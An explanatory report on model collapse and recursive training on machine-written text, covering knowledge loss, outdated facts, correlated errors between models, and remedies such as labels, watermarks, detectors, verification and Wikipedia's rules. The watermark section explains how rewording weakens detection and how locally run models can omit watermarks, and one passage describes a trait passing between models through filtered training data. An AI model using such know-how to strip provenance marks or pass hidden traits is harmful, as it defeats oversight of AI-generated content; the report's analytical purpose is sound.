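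New human text limits this. If a share α of each new batch is synthetic, the lean settles at bα/(1 − α). That is about a third of b when 24 per cent of new text is synthetic, exactly b at 50 per cent, and 9b at 90 per cent. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a related effect in diffusion models, which many image generators use. Truncation, one of four sources of error in the study, is enough by itself to pull the models progressively away from the real data, even when every round includes a fixed share of new real data.

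Models from different companies have different quirks, some of which will cancel out. But the companies train on much of the same text and use similar methods, so their models probably share some biases. One likely shared bias is towards common wording and well-known cases, since any program that favours high-probability text will have it.

Selection could reduce or increase such a bias. Most of the studies above feed a model's raw output into the next round, whereas people on the web discard bad answers, correct some of the rest and publish what they like. Barzilai and Shamir cite work showing that even minimal feedback from the truth can greatly reduce the risk of collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that image models degrade less when researchers choose the training data by entropy. But *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a finding that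 biased selection can speed up collapse.

Developers' quality filters would probably remove the jackrabbits, but the filters can't restore a fact that no page in the collection still mentions. No published experiment seems to have combined old and new human text, several companies' models and realistic filters at anything like the scale of a commercial training run.

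## What recursive training implies for the reliability of later models

Research on model collapse compares a model's output with the data used to train the first model, whether or not those data were true. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, for instance, describes collapse as drift from a fixed baseline of human-written data.

Suppose nine in ten pages about a minor battle give the wrong year. A model that gives the wrong year nine times in ten matches the original text perfectly, so it hasn't collapsed under any definition. If a later model looks up the army's records and always gives the right year, that correction counts as a small collapse under several definitions, because the model's answers are less varied and further from the original text.

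A recursive training loop can be stable and still preserve a false claim indefinitely. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* presents a proof that models trained on purely synthetic data can avoid collapse by filtering their output according to their own confidence. The method needs no outside validation, but a false claim in which the model has high confidence would pass the filter in every generation.

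Later models could become less reliable in three ways. They could lose rare knowledge, they could keep repeating particular errors, or their agreement with other sources could stop counting as evidence because the sources are no longer independent. Collapse theory mostly concerns the first, but the other two can happen without collapse.

### Fluent text with fewer facts

*Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested how recursive training affects the facts a model can state. The researchers took Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with a billion weights, and fine-tuned it for up to 15 generations on 8,000 short Wikipedia passages. In each generation, the previous model wrote 25, 50 or 100 per cent of the training passages. The researchers then asked the models 100 questions in each of five subjects, including world religions and US history.

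With 25 or 50 per cent synthetic text, the models kept answering fluently and in the right format while their accuracy fell. Keisha and colleagues call this stage knowledge collapse. When asked what drew the Spanish to America, the fourth-generation model in the 25 per cent run correctly chose the expansion of Spain's territories, but the sixth chose "Escaping oppression at home" and gave it a probability of 0.94. With wholly synthetic text, the sixth-generation model produced fragments about a holy church, so a reader could at least tell that something was wrong.

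Some of this may reflect the format of the prompt rather than a loss of facts. On US history, models trained on text that was 50 per cent synthetic averaged 72 per cent accuracy over ten generations when the prompt asked for a short answer, but only 41 per cent when it began with worked examples. The models could evidently still produce some facts in one format but not in the other.

The three mixtures also all contained synthetic text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of synthetic passages from the effect of repeatedly fine-tuning a small model on text that had little to do with the questions. The subject of the text clearly mattered. When Keisha and colleagues used only passages related to religion, accuracy on world religions fell by 0.05 percentage points a generation instead of 0.84.

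In medicine, a loss of rare knowledge can directly cause false statements. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 and the larger Qwen3-8B on medical records, then trained fresh copies only on the previous generation's output. After four rounds, the vocabulary of the generated radiology reports had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample the researchers examined. The rate of false reassurance, in which a report sounds reassuring but misses a life-threatening condition, tripled to 40 per cent.

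An encyclopedia entry could fail in the same way. If the only article about a lawsuit against a minor politician had dropped out of the training data, the entry might state that the politician had never faced legal trouble. The experiment was a harsh test, though, because no human-written text was added to the training data after the start.

He and colleagues also found that varied vocabulary is a poor guide to quality. In notes from eye clinics, the number of different words rose from 11,195 to 37,456, while terms for types of glaucoma became 78.5 per cent rarer. Much of the new vocabulary was irrelevant, so anyone judging the notes by the number of different words would have thought they had improved.

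### Facts that go out of date

A fact can also stop being true while models go on copying it. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested this with 2,000 invented people, each living in one of 50 cities. Between generations, each person moved to another city with a set probability. Le used OPT-125m, the small model from the *Nature* experiment on collapse, and trained it in each of ten generations on a mixture of new text about where people now lived and text generated by the previous model.

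In some runs, every generation started again from OPT's original weights. In others, it continued from the previous generation's weights, as a developer might when updating an existing model. These are the results with 30 per cent fresh text:

| Chance of moving per generation | Restarted models: correct | Restarted models: outdated | Continued models: correct | Continued models: outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
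| 0% | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% |

Models trained only on fresh text got between 52 and 55 per cent right at every rate of change, and at most 3 per cent of their answers were outdated.

When nobody moved, the restarted models lost knowledge but had no outdated cities to give as answers. Once people began to move, wrong answers replaced some of the lost ones. Models that continued from old weights built up facts over the generations, but they also kept outdated ones. At the highest rate of change, these models gave three outdated answers for every four correct ones.

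Le describes the loop with one equation for q, the share of facts that a generation gets right:

q′ = φ + (1 − φ) · σ · (1 − u) · q

Here q′ is the share in the next generation, φ is the chance that fresh text alone supplies a fact, σ is the chance that copying preserves it, and u is the chance that the fact changes. If φ is 20 per cent and σ is 80 per cent, q settles at 56 per cent when no facts change and at 47 per cent when a tenth of them change in every generation.

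Le estimated φ and σ from the runs in which nobody moved. For moderately common facts, the equation then predicted the accuracy of the restarted models in the other runs to within 2.3 percentage points on average. The equation didn't work for the most common facts or for models that kept their weights.

Much of an encyclopedia belongs in the top row of the table because facts such as birthplaces don't change. Officeholders, populations and company owners do, and Grokipedia's months without edits in 2026 would have left many such entries out of date. A claim that was false from the start could persist in the same way, perhaps for longer, because an obscure error may never be corrected in later text, whereas the fresh text in Le's experiment always stated the truth.

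### The range of claims

If models were losing rare knowledge from one generation to the next, their answers should cover a narrower range of claims. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured that range in 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. They gave the models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated:

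diversity = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Here p_i is the share of claims in group i. Four equally common claims give a diversity of 4. If one claim makes up 97 per cent of the total and three others 1 per cent each, diversity is only about 1.2.

Diversity rose over time in most model families, but not in Qwen. GPT-5 had the highest average of the models, at 2,621, but the top 40 Google results for each topic scored at least 3,110, or 18.7 per cent more. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. Retrieval increased diversity, though Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if machine-written pages come to dominate search results.

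These results are evidence against a general narrowing up to 2025. They don't show that the claims were true, because an invented detail raises the score as much as an obscure fact does. Every topic had a reasonably good Wikipedia article, so the study provides little evidence about the subjects most likely to vanish.

People's knowledge could narrow even if the models' output doesn't. Peterson (2024) calls this "knowledge collapse" in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* and simulates it. In the simulation, the truth is a bell-shaped curve with wide tails. Twenty-five people repeatedly choose between paying for a sample from the whole curve, which stands for work such as archival research, and paying for a cheaper AI sample from the middle of it. The latest 100 samples form the public's picture of the curve. Every ten rounds, a new generation takes that picture as the full range of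 what there is to know.

Peterson measured the gap between the public's picture and the true curve on a scale from 0, for identical curves, to 1, for curves that don't overlap. After nine generations the gap was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20 per cent cheaper and 0.40 when they were half the price. Peterson describes the gap at half price as 3.2 times the gap without a discount, but the published distances give a ratio of about 4.4.

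Peterson's simulation shows how knowledge might narrow, but it doesn't measure whether it has. It assumes that AI supplies only the middle of the curve, so it can't be evidence that real systems do. The outcome also depends on how quickly people learn that rare knowledge is valuable. When they learned quickly, they bought more of it and offset part of the discount's effect. The public ends up with a narrow picture even though every sample in the simulation is true.

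In another economic model, from *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), general knowledge eventually vanishes even though AI gives people good personal advice. The critique *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that this happens only if people sharply reduce their own effort once AI meets their immediate needs. Professional norms or curiosity could sustain that effort.

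Le offers a simpler account of the same feedback. Suppose that researching a question yourself costs 30 per cent of what a correct answer is worth. While a model is right more than 70 per cent of the time, people do better by asking it, so fewer of them write fresh text and later models get worse. If accuracy falls below 70 per cent, people return to research. Accuracy settles at 70 per cent, where people are no better off than they were without the model. This result assumes that everyone faces the same cost. When Le let costs vary, people who found research expensive gained from the model.

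### Three sources or one

Copying weakens evidence even when the copied claim is true. As an illustration, suppose a reader starts with even odds on a claim, and each source that makes it is four times as likely to do so if it is true as if it is false. With n independent sources:

final odds = starting odds × 4^n

Three independent sources give odds of 64 to 1 that the claim is true, or a probability of 98.5 per cent. If all three copied the same original, they provide only as much evidence as one source, and the odds are 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. A reader who mistakes the copies for independent sources will estimate the risk of error at 1.5 per cent when it is 20 per cent.

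The calculation assumes that the sources are equally good and that copying adds nothing. A newspaper that checked a claim before repeating it would add some evidence. Two writers who never read each other may still depend on the same faulty archive. Most real cases probably fall between 80 and 98.5 per cent, and laundered claims are hard to place in that range because the copying leaves no trace.

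Asking a second language model doesn't necessarily supply a second source. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that two models both accept a false claim as:

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same 1 per cent of false claims. If the correlation is 0.36, both will accept the same 4.2 per cent.

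According to one way of reading models' internal activity, the average correlation between models from different families was 0.26, lower than for models from the same family. Across 15 open-weight models and five sets of claims, however, pairing models from different families barely reduced the share of false claims that both accepted, from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered more than which company made it.

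Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that nine leading models, used together as judges, provide only about two votes' worth of independent information. If each independent vote for a claim multiplied its odds by 4, nine votes would multiply them by 262,144, while two would multiply them by 16.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions both missed, despite having no publicly stated connection. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. As models improve, readers may therefore see fewer mistakes but find them harder to catch by asking another model.

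Concentration could have a similar effect. Using a theoretical model, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, 2026) found that replacing several specialised AI systems with a single global one worsens people's learning in at least one respect.

### A simple model of accumulating errors

A second illustration shows how much depends on correction. Suppose people's writing has an error rate of h, and machine-written text makes up a share m of the training data. That text repeats the previous model's error rate, e, and adds new errors at a rate of δ. Before training, someone finds and corrects a share c of the errors in the machine-written text. The next model's error rate is:

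e′ = (1 − m)h + m(1 − c)(e + δ)

To find where the rate settles, set e′ equal to e:

e = [(1 − m)h + m(1 − c)δ] / [1 − m(1 − c)]

The table starts from an error rate of 2 per cent, with h at 2 per cent and δ at 1 per cent.

| Machine share (m) | Share corrected (c) | After one generation | After three | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 3% |
| 90% | 0% | 2.9% | 4.4% | 11% |
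| 90% | 50% | 1.6% | 1.3% | about 1.2% |

If errors go uncorrected, raising the machine-written share of training data from 50 to 90 per cent nearly quadruples the long-run error rate, because more of each generation's errors carry over into the next. If half the errors are corrected, the rate falls below that of human writing.

With these numbers, correcting a third of the errors keeps the rate at 2 per cent. A new model inherits a 2 per cent error rate and adds 1 per cent, and correcting a third of that total brings it back to 2. In general, the share to correct is δ/(h + δ), whatever the machine share. The machine share does affect how far the error rate rises if too little is corrected.

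The formula assumes that a model's error rate equals that of its training text, that people don't copy from machines, and that a correction never introduces a new mistake. It also gives every fact the same chance of correction, although a wrong date for a famous battle is far easier to catch than one for a village school. Because it leaves out competition between versions of a claim, it may overstate the effect of isolated errors and understate that of a mistake that one company's model makes in thousands of entries.

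None of the input values comes from a measurement. Visokay and colleagues' estimate that about 24 per cent of crawled pages contain some machine-written text is a rough guide to m, but nobody has a comparable figure for c.

### The argument from improving models

Better models could raise the corrected share. A model that searches for sources before it writes can detect that two pages disagree, open the document they both cite and reject an inherited error. In Le's simulation, the average benefit rose from 0.70 to 0.93 when people could also check an AI answer with a sixth of the effort of researching the question themselves, and do that research if the answer was wrong. A value of 1 represents a correct answer that takes no effort to get. Le has shown this only in theory and simulation, not with trained models or real users.

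In that simulation, a check always reveals the truth. A real model checks one page against others, so it may confirm a laundered claim by finding two more copies of it. Judging whether a claim sounds plausible doesn't help much either. In a separate test with OPT-125m, Le kept the half of each generation's text to which the model assigned the highest probability, and trained the next generation on it. By the tenth generation, the training text had only 5 per cent of its original rare words, compared with 57 per cent when Le kept a random half. The proof that confidence filtering can prevent collapse concerns a different method, but neither kind of filter uses outside information about whether a claim is true.

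The other reason for optimism is that new models became much more accurate while the web filled with machine-written text. A modest amount of such text therefore does not quickly ruin every later model. Any harm so far has been smaller than the gains from other changes developers made.

Developers of later models used more computing power, filtered their data better, trained models to reason at length and connected them to search engines. These models might have improved even more if they had been trained on a cleaner web. Search also complicates comparisons with earlier models, because a model can give better answers overall while the knowledge of obscure subjects stored in its parameters gets worse.

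Standard tests could also miss the damage, as they did in the *Nature Medicine* study of false medical text. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues write in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs* that the evidence on the severity of collapse is fragmented, partly because researchers measure collapse in different ways.

It is also too early to tell from a few years of improvement whether the feedback loop will level off soon or has barely started. In the error model, the error rates of the runs with 50 and 90 per cent machine text differ by only 0.4 percentage points after one generation, but one eventually settles at almost four times the other.

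A fairer test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on web pages from before 2022 and the other on recent pages, and ask both about obscure subjects whose facts haven't changed. The recent pages would need to cover those subjects as well as the older pages do, or the test would measure changes in coverage along with the effect of machine-written text.

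## How the loop can be interrupted

Publishers, companies that collect web text, model developers and encyclopedia editors can each interrupt the loop at a different point. Most of their tools detect machine-written text rather than false claims. Most also identify text only by its wording or website, so they can miss a model's claim once it has been rephrased on another site.

### Labels and the law

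The simplest remedy is to mark text as machine-generated with a software-readable label in a web page's code or a file's metadata, the hidden record of its author, date and origin. A crawler can read the label with almost no computation, then skip the page or store the label with the text. But the label is lost when someone pastes a paragraph into a blog post.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, so that software can detect it as artificial. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems launched on or after that date and since 2 December to older ones, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (2026) lists an exception for minor editing and gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide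 turnover, whichever is higher. The marks must be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible".

Text already in circulation before 2 August needs no mark, though the European Commission recommends adding one where feasible, according to Cobalt, another law firm. Most of Grokipedia as it stood in the summer is therefore exempt. A separate rule requires publishers to tell readers when text on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. Grokipedia's "fact-checked by Grok" label describes a review by a model, which probably wouldn't meet the requirement for human review.

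China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require a visible label on generated text and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden label and add a visible notice if they find it. Users can get text without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. The hidden label, like any other metadata, is easily lost when text is copied.

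The AI Act may also reveal more about what models train on. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. In its template for the summary, the Commission asks large developers to list the top 10 per cent of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. A developer that had scraped most of Grokipedia's six million entries would probably have to name the site. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

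### Watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words, so it survives copying and pasting. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) gives a simplified example from Xiang Li, first author of the paper on OpenAI's watermark, textGrain. A model completing "The weather today is" gives "warm" and "cold" equal chances. Half of the possible secret keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 per cent, and the other half lower it to 30 per cent. Each word still has a 50 per cent chance when averaged over all keys, so readers notice nothing. A detector with the right key can check whether the text contains the favoured words unusually often.

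If k of the n choices in a passage went the key's way, the detector can compute:

z = (k − n/2) / (√n / 2)

For text without the watermark, z averages zero and exceeds 2.33 only about 1 per cent of the time. With 100 choices at 70 per cent each, k is about 70 and z is about 4, which is easy to detect. With 25 choices, z averages only 2, so the detector would miss most such passages.

Factual writing allows fewer word choices than a story does. A watermark cannot change the last word of "The capital of Wales is Cardiff" without making the sentence false. 樊 reports that detection drops markedly on mathematics for the same reason, and dense encyclopedia entries might have the same problem to a lesser degree.

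OpenAI released textGrain on 5 October 2026. With the detector set to flag 1 per cent of unmarked text, it caught about 95 per cent of 400-token passages on psychology and 80 per cent of 200-token ones. Editing weakened the signal quickly. In 400-token passages, replacing 10 per cent of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92 to 66 per cent, and replacing 25 per cent cut it to 17 per cent. The signal depends on the preceding words as well as the key, so replacing one word can also spoil the test for several words after it. If it depended on the previous four words, replacing a quarter of the words at random would leave only about 24 per cent (0.75^5) of words unchanged along with the four before them.

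OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations" in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Mistral, the French AI company, reported stronger results on 2 December in *Keyrings and TextOrca*, with detection rates of 91 to 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The two companies' tests aren't directly comparable.

Anyone filtering a crawl would need a detector for each company's watermark, and OpenAI gives only vetted researchers and organisations access to its detector. OpenAI's watermark is on by default only for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, and business customers elsewhere can choose whether to use it. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's watermark works at the sampling stage, where a program picks each token. People who run a downloadable model on their own computers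 control that stage and can leave out any such watermark.

Even a perfect watermark wouldn't have stopped the false claim about a flood at the Welsh quarry from spreading, because the journalist who read it in a chatbot's answer wrote the newspaper article in their own words, so the article would have no watermark. Removing all watermarked text would also discard some good text. Anthropic says a mark shows only that content "may have been processed by Claude", which could include a person's article that Claude had tidied up.

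### Stable logs and checked citations

DiResta and Robertson argue that a machine-written encyclopedia needs an edit log stable enough to make it accountable, which Grokipedia's, with its relabelled decisions, is not. A publisher could make such changes easy to detect with a hash, a short code that a program computes from a piece of data. Each log entry's hash would also depend on the one before:

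h_i = H(entry_i, h_{i−1})

Altering an old entry in the log changes its hash and every later one, so anyone who had saved a recent hash could detect the change. To help people trace errors, each entry would have to include the old and new text, the sources and the model version. The log would not correct copies on other websites.

Publishers could also check every citation before an entry goes online by opening the source and looking for the claim. Models now often get facts right and find useful references, but they usually fail to match each statement with the source that supports it, Sage Ross said in September (Wiki Education, *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI*, 2026). Ross is chief technology officer of Wiki Education, an American non-profit that trains students and academics to edit Wikipedia.

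A citation check would have flagged the citation to the county history, which never mentioned a flood, but not the one to the later newspaper article, which did. To catch a laundered claim, a checker has to find out where the newspaper got it, and the reporter may not have named a source.

### Blocking known sites

Developers and search companies can exclude a website by its address. This takes almost no effort and works well against a single large source such as Grokipedia or Halupedia, but it is harder with thousands of small ones. The French technology news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites whose content is largely AI-generated. Wikipedia found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them, according to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026). About one in nine of the listed sites had therefore already been cited on Wikipedia, whose rules are meant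 to exclude them.

Blocking a website from training data does not exclude copies of its text on other sites. Blocking known government and news sites would have missed 88 per cent of the Chinese state-scripted text that Waight and colleagues found in a training set. Blocking Grokipedia's address would likewise miss copies made from the downloadable data set of its launch version.

### Using text from before ChatGPT

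Developers can also prefer text that crawlers stored before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when language models had written very little of the web. They should go by the date an archive saved the page, because publishers can put any date on an article. The work on accumulating data suggests that old text also helps preserve rare facts.

These archives are free of Grokipedia's errors but not of older ones, such as the wrong year for the Casio watch and the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". They also include Lsjbot's millions of articles.

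The main drawback is that the archives contain no new knowledge. If a fact has a 10 per cent chance of changing each year, only about 66 per cent (0.9^4) of such facts in a four-year-old archive are still current. The share would be much higher for birthplaces and probably lower for the names of government ministers. The archives also lack discoveries made after 2022 and people who became notable after that year. A developer can add newer text from selected sources or rely on retrieval for recent facts, but either way must again decide which new pages to trust.

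### Detecting machine text

Detectors estimate from the writing alone whether a model produced it. The best ones make few mistakes on ordinary prose. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that Pangram, a commercial detector, had near-zero rates of both false positives and false negatives. Wiki Education ran years of its students' work through Pangram, which flagged nothing written before ChatGPT's release.

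No false alarms in a sample doesn't mean a rate of zero. If a detector flags none of 1,000 human-written articles, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. On a web crawl, small rates become large numbers:

| False-positive rate | Human-written pages removed from a billion |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million |
| 0.3% | 3 million |
| 0.1% | 1 million |

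Filtering machine-written pages out of training data may be worthwhile even if it also removes millions of human-written ones. Suppose 24 per cent of a billion crawled pages are machine-written, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the human-written pages. Filtering removes 216 million machine-written pages and 7.6 million human-written ones, and the machine-written share falls to about 3 per cent.

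The loss would matter more if the errors were concentrated in particular kinds of page. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, reports that Pangram wrongly flagged bibliographies and outlines of headings and fragments as AI-generated. A developer who didn't remove such material before running the detector might lose a disproportionate number of reference pages. If one of those were the only page about a village, the training data would lose the facts on that page.

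AI text that Pangram mislabels as human is harder to count, and Wiki Education's mid-year update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), says the organisation has no good way to measure it. Programs that rewrite AI text to avoid detection are also improving. Like a watermark detector, Pangram cannot detect a model's false claim when a person repeats it in their own words.

### Verifying text before training

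Developers can also check synthetic text for errors and train only on what passes. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues studied this in 2024 using a simplified classification problem, matrix eigenvalue calculations and news summaries. They found that even imperfect checks can prevent model collapse.

The basic condition is easy to derive. Suppose a share p of the statements is false, and a verifier keeps a share a of the true ones and b of the false ones. The false share of what remains is:

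pb / (pb + (1 − p)a)

A verifier can make many mistakes and still reduce the share of false statements, as long as it keeps a larger share of the true statements than of the false ones. If 10 per cent of statements are false and the verifier keeps 90 per cent of the true ones and 30 per cent of the false ones, the false share falls to 3.6 per cent.

The condition may hold for famous subjects but fail for obscure ones. A verifier that relies on plausibility might reject a true but odd fact about a village and accept an invented one that sounds normal. If it kept 40 per cent of the true statements about villages and 50 per cent of the false ones, it would discard most of the true statements and raise the false share from 10 to 12.2 per cent.

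In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), Bingji Yi and colleagues analysed linear regression with an outside verifier, either a person or a better model. Verification improved the results at first, but over many rounds the model converged on the verifier's own estimate. Unless the verifier was perfectly reliable, the gains stopped and could reverse. If developers used one encyclopedia to verify their synthetic data, later models would tend to inherit that encyclopedia's mistakes.

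Fact-checking can also miss traits that one model passes to another through training data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate data unrelated to owls, and fine-tuned the original model on that data. The original model then preferred owls too, even though the researchers had filtered the data. The effect did not appear when the two models had different starting points. A future Grok fine-tuned from the same base as the Grok that wrote Grokipedia might pick up traits this way from error-free entries, though a model trained from scratch probably would not.

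Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, changed the training procedure instead of the data. They had noticed that a model assigns unusually high probabilities to text it wrote itself. Their method therefore skips every token to which the model already gives more than a set probability, such as 0.9:

loss = −log p if p ≤ 0.9, and 0 otherwise

Researchers fine-tuned small models in six stages. At each stage, the latest model regenerated the existing training text and the researchers added a batch of new human-written text. The human-written share of the training data fell from 100 to about 15 per cent. Models trained with a new loss function tolerated over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they began to collapse.

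This protects rare wording and facts, but it doesn't guard against a false claim that is new to the model. The model assigns such a claim a low probability, so the method trains on it in full. The method may also work less well on text generated by other companies' models, since a model that hadn't been fine-tuned on the original articles showed no extra confidence in text generated by one that had.

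Developers can also keep suspect text in the training data and label its source, for example by putting a web address and a note such as "written by a model" before each document. Experiments with source labels have had mixed results, and none appears to have tested whether labels make a model give less weight to an unreliable encyclopedia. If a newspaper repeated a claim from the encyclopedia, the claim would carry the newspaper's label, which wouldn't show where it originated.

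### Wikipedia's rules and cleanup

Wikipedia's editors have tried to keep model-written text out of the encyclopedia. In August 2025 they let administrators delete obviously machine-generated, unchecked articles without the usual seven-day discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. Under a guideline of 24 November 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), models should not be used to generate new articles from scratch.

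On 20 March 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia voted 40 to 2 to extend the ban on using language models to cover generating or rewriting any article content, Quartz reported. Editors can still use a model to suggest copyedits to their own writing, or to help translate an article into English if they know the original language well enough to check the result. The guideline warns against acting on writing style alone, since some people naturally write like a chatbot.

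WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group founded in 2023, finds and repairs AI-generated text on Wikipedia. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes how its members look for suspicious phrases, then check the citations, the article's history and the same author's other edits. An article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real German and French sources, but the French one was about a different creature. Even a very high detector score does not by itself justify deleting an article without discussion.

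Wiki Education has the best figures on what such checks find. Pangram flagged 178 of the 3,078 new articles that people in Wiki Education's programmes had created since 2022, and staff then checked the flagged articles against their sources. Only 7 per cent had invented sources, but more than two-thirds failed verification: they cited real, relevant-looking sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification. Some of those statements may still be true, as with the claim about Feist's father.

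The review took about half of Wiki Education's staff a month. A model can write an article like LLMpedia's for a quarter of a cent, so anyone who generates text without checking it can easily create more work than volunteers can handle. When the staff proposed deleting several articles full of invented content, other editors objected, so some of the staff's work didn't last.

Early warnings seem to have helped. In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education checked new edits with Pangram almost immediately and emailed anyone whose text it flagged. About 5 per cent of participants added flagged text to live articles, compared with the 25 per cent that staff had expected from earlier trends. Wiki Education had no comparison group, and some people may have learned to avoid detection instead of writing their own text.

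AI-generated text can also enter Wikipedia through translation. The Open Knowledge Association pays people to translate Wikipedia articles, often with AI, and some of the translations contained invented material. 404 Media reported that the association's translators had used Grok before switching to ChatGPT and Claude, so Grok's text was reaching Wikipedia in a way that a ban on citing Grokipedia doesn't cover. Editors decided to block any of these translators who receive four justified warnings within six months for text that fails verification.

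### The case for AI with human editors

A ban on model-written text also excludes good model-written text. In 2024, FutureHouse's WikiCrow articles about genes contained fewer unsupported statements than Wikipedia's, but an editor could not paste them into the English Wikipedia today. DiResta and Robertson think that many Grokipedia entries are thorough and well structured. They also think that an AI-assisted encyclopedia, particularly one with human editors, could cover events and notable people more broadly and deeply. Adair, who found 32 errors in his own entry, makes a similar case for AI assistance at Wikipedia, whose editors he describes as overworked.

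There is more agreement about using AI to help editors than the ban suggests. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said in June that AI could not be trusted to edit articles directly but could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026). Wiki Education recommends AI for finding gaps and sources. In an anonymous survey of seven of its classes, students who had used AI called it helpful in 87 per cent of their responses, and none reported using it to draft text. The survey had only 102 responses and relied on students to report their own use.

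The main disagreement is over whether a model should write the first draft. A model's draft saves time only if checking it takes less time than researching and writing the article, and Wiki Education found that checking took longer. Most of the edits it reversed had looked acceptable on a quick reading, so an editor who skims a draft without opening its sources would approve many of the same errors. Better models could change this, especially if they quoted the passage that supports each sentence.

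At one hour per entry, checking the six million entries in an encyclopedia the size of Grokipedia would still take about 3,000 people working full-time for a year. An hour is probably too little for entries that average nearly 4,000 words. Editors would have to choose which entries to check, and if they started with the most popular, the obscure ones would wait longest.
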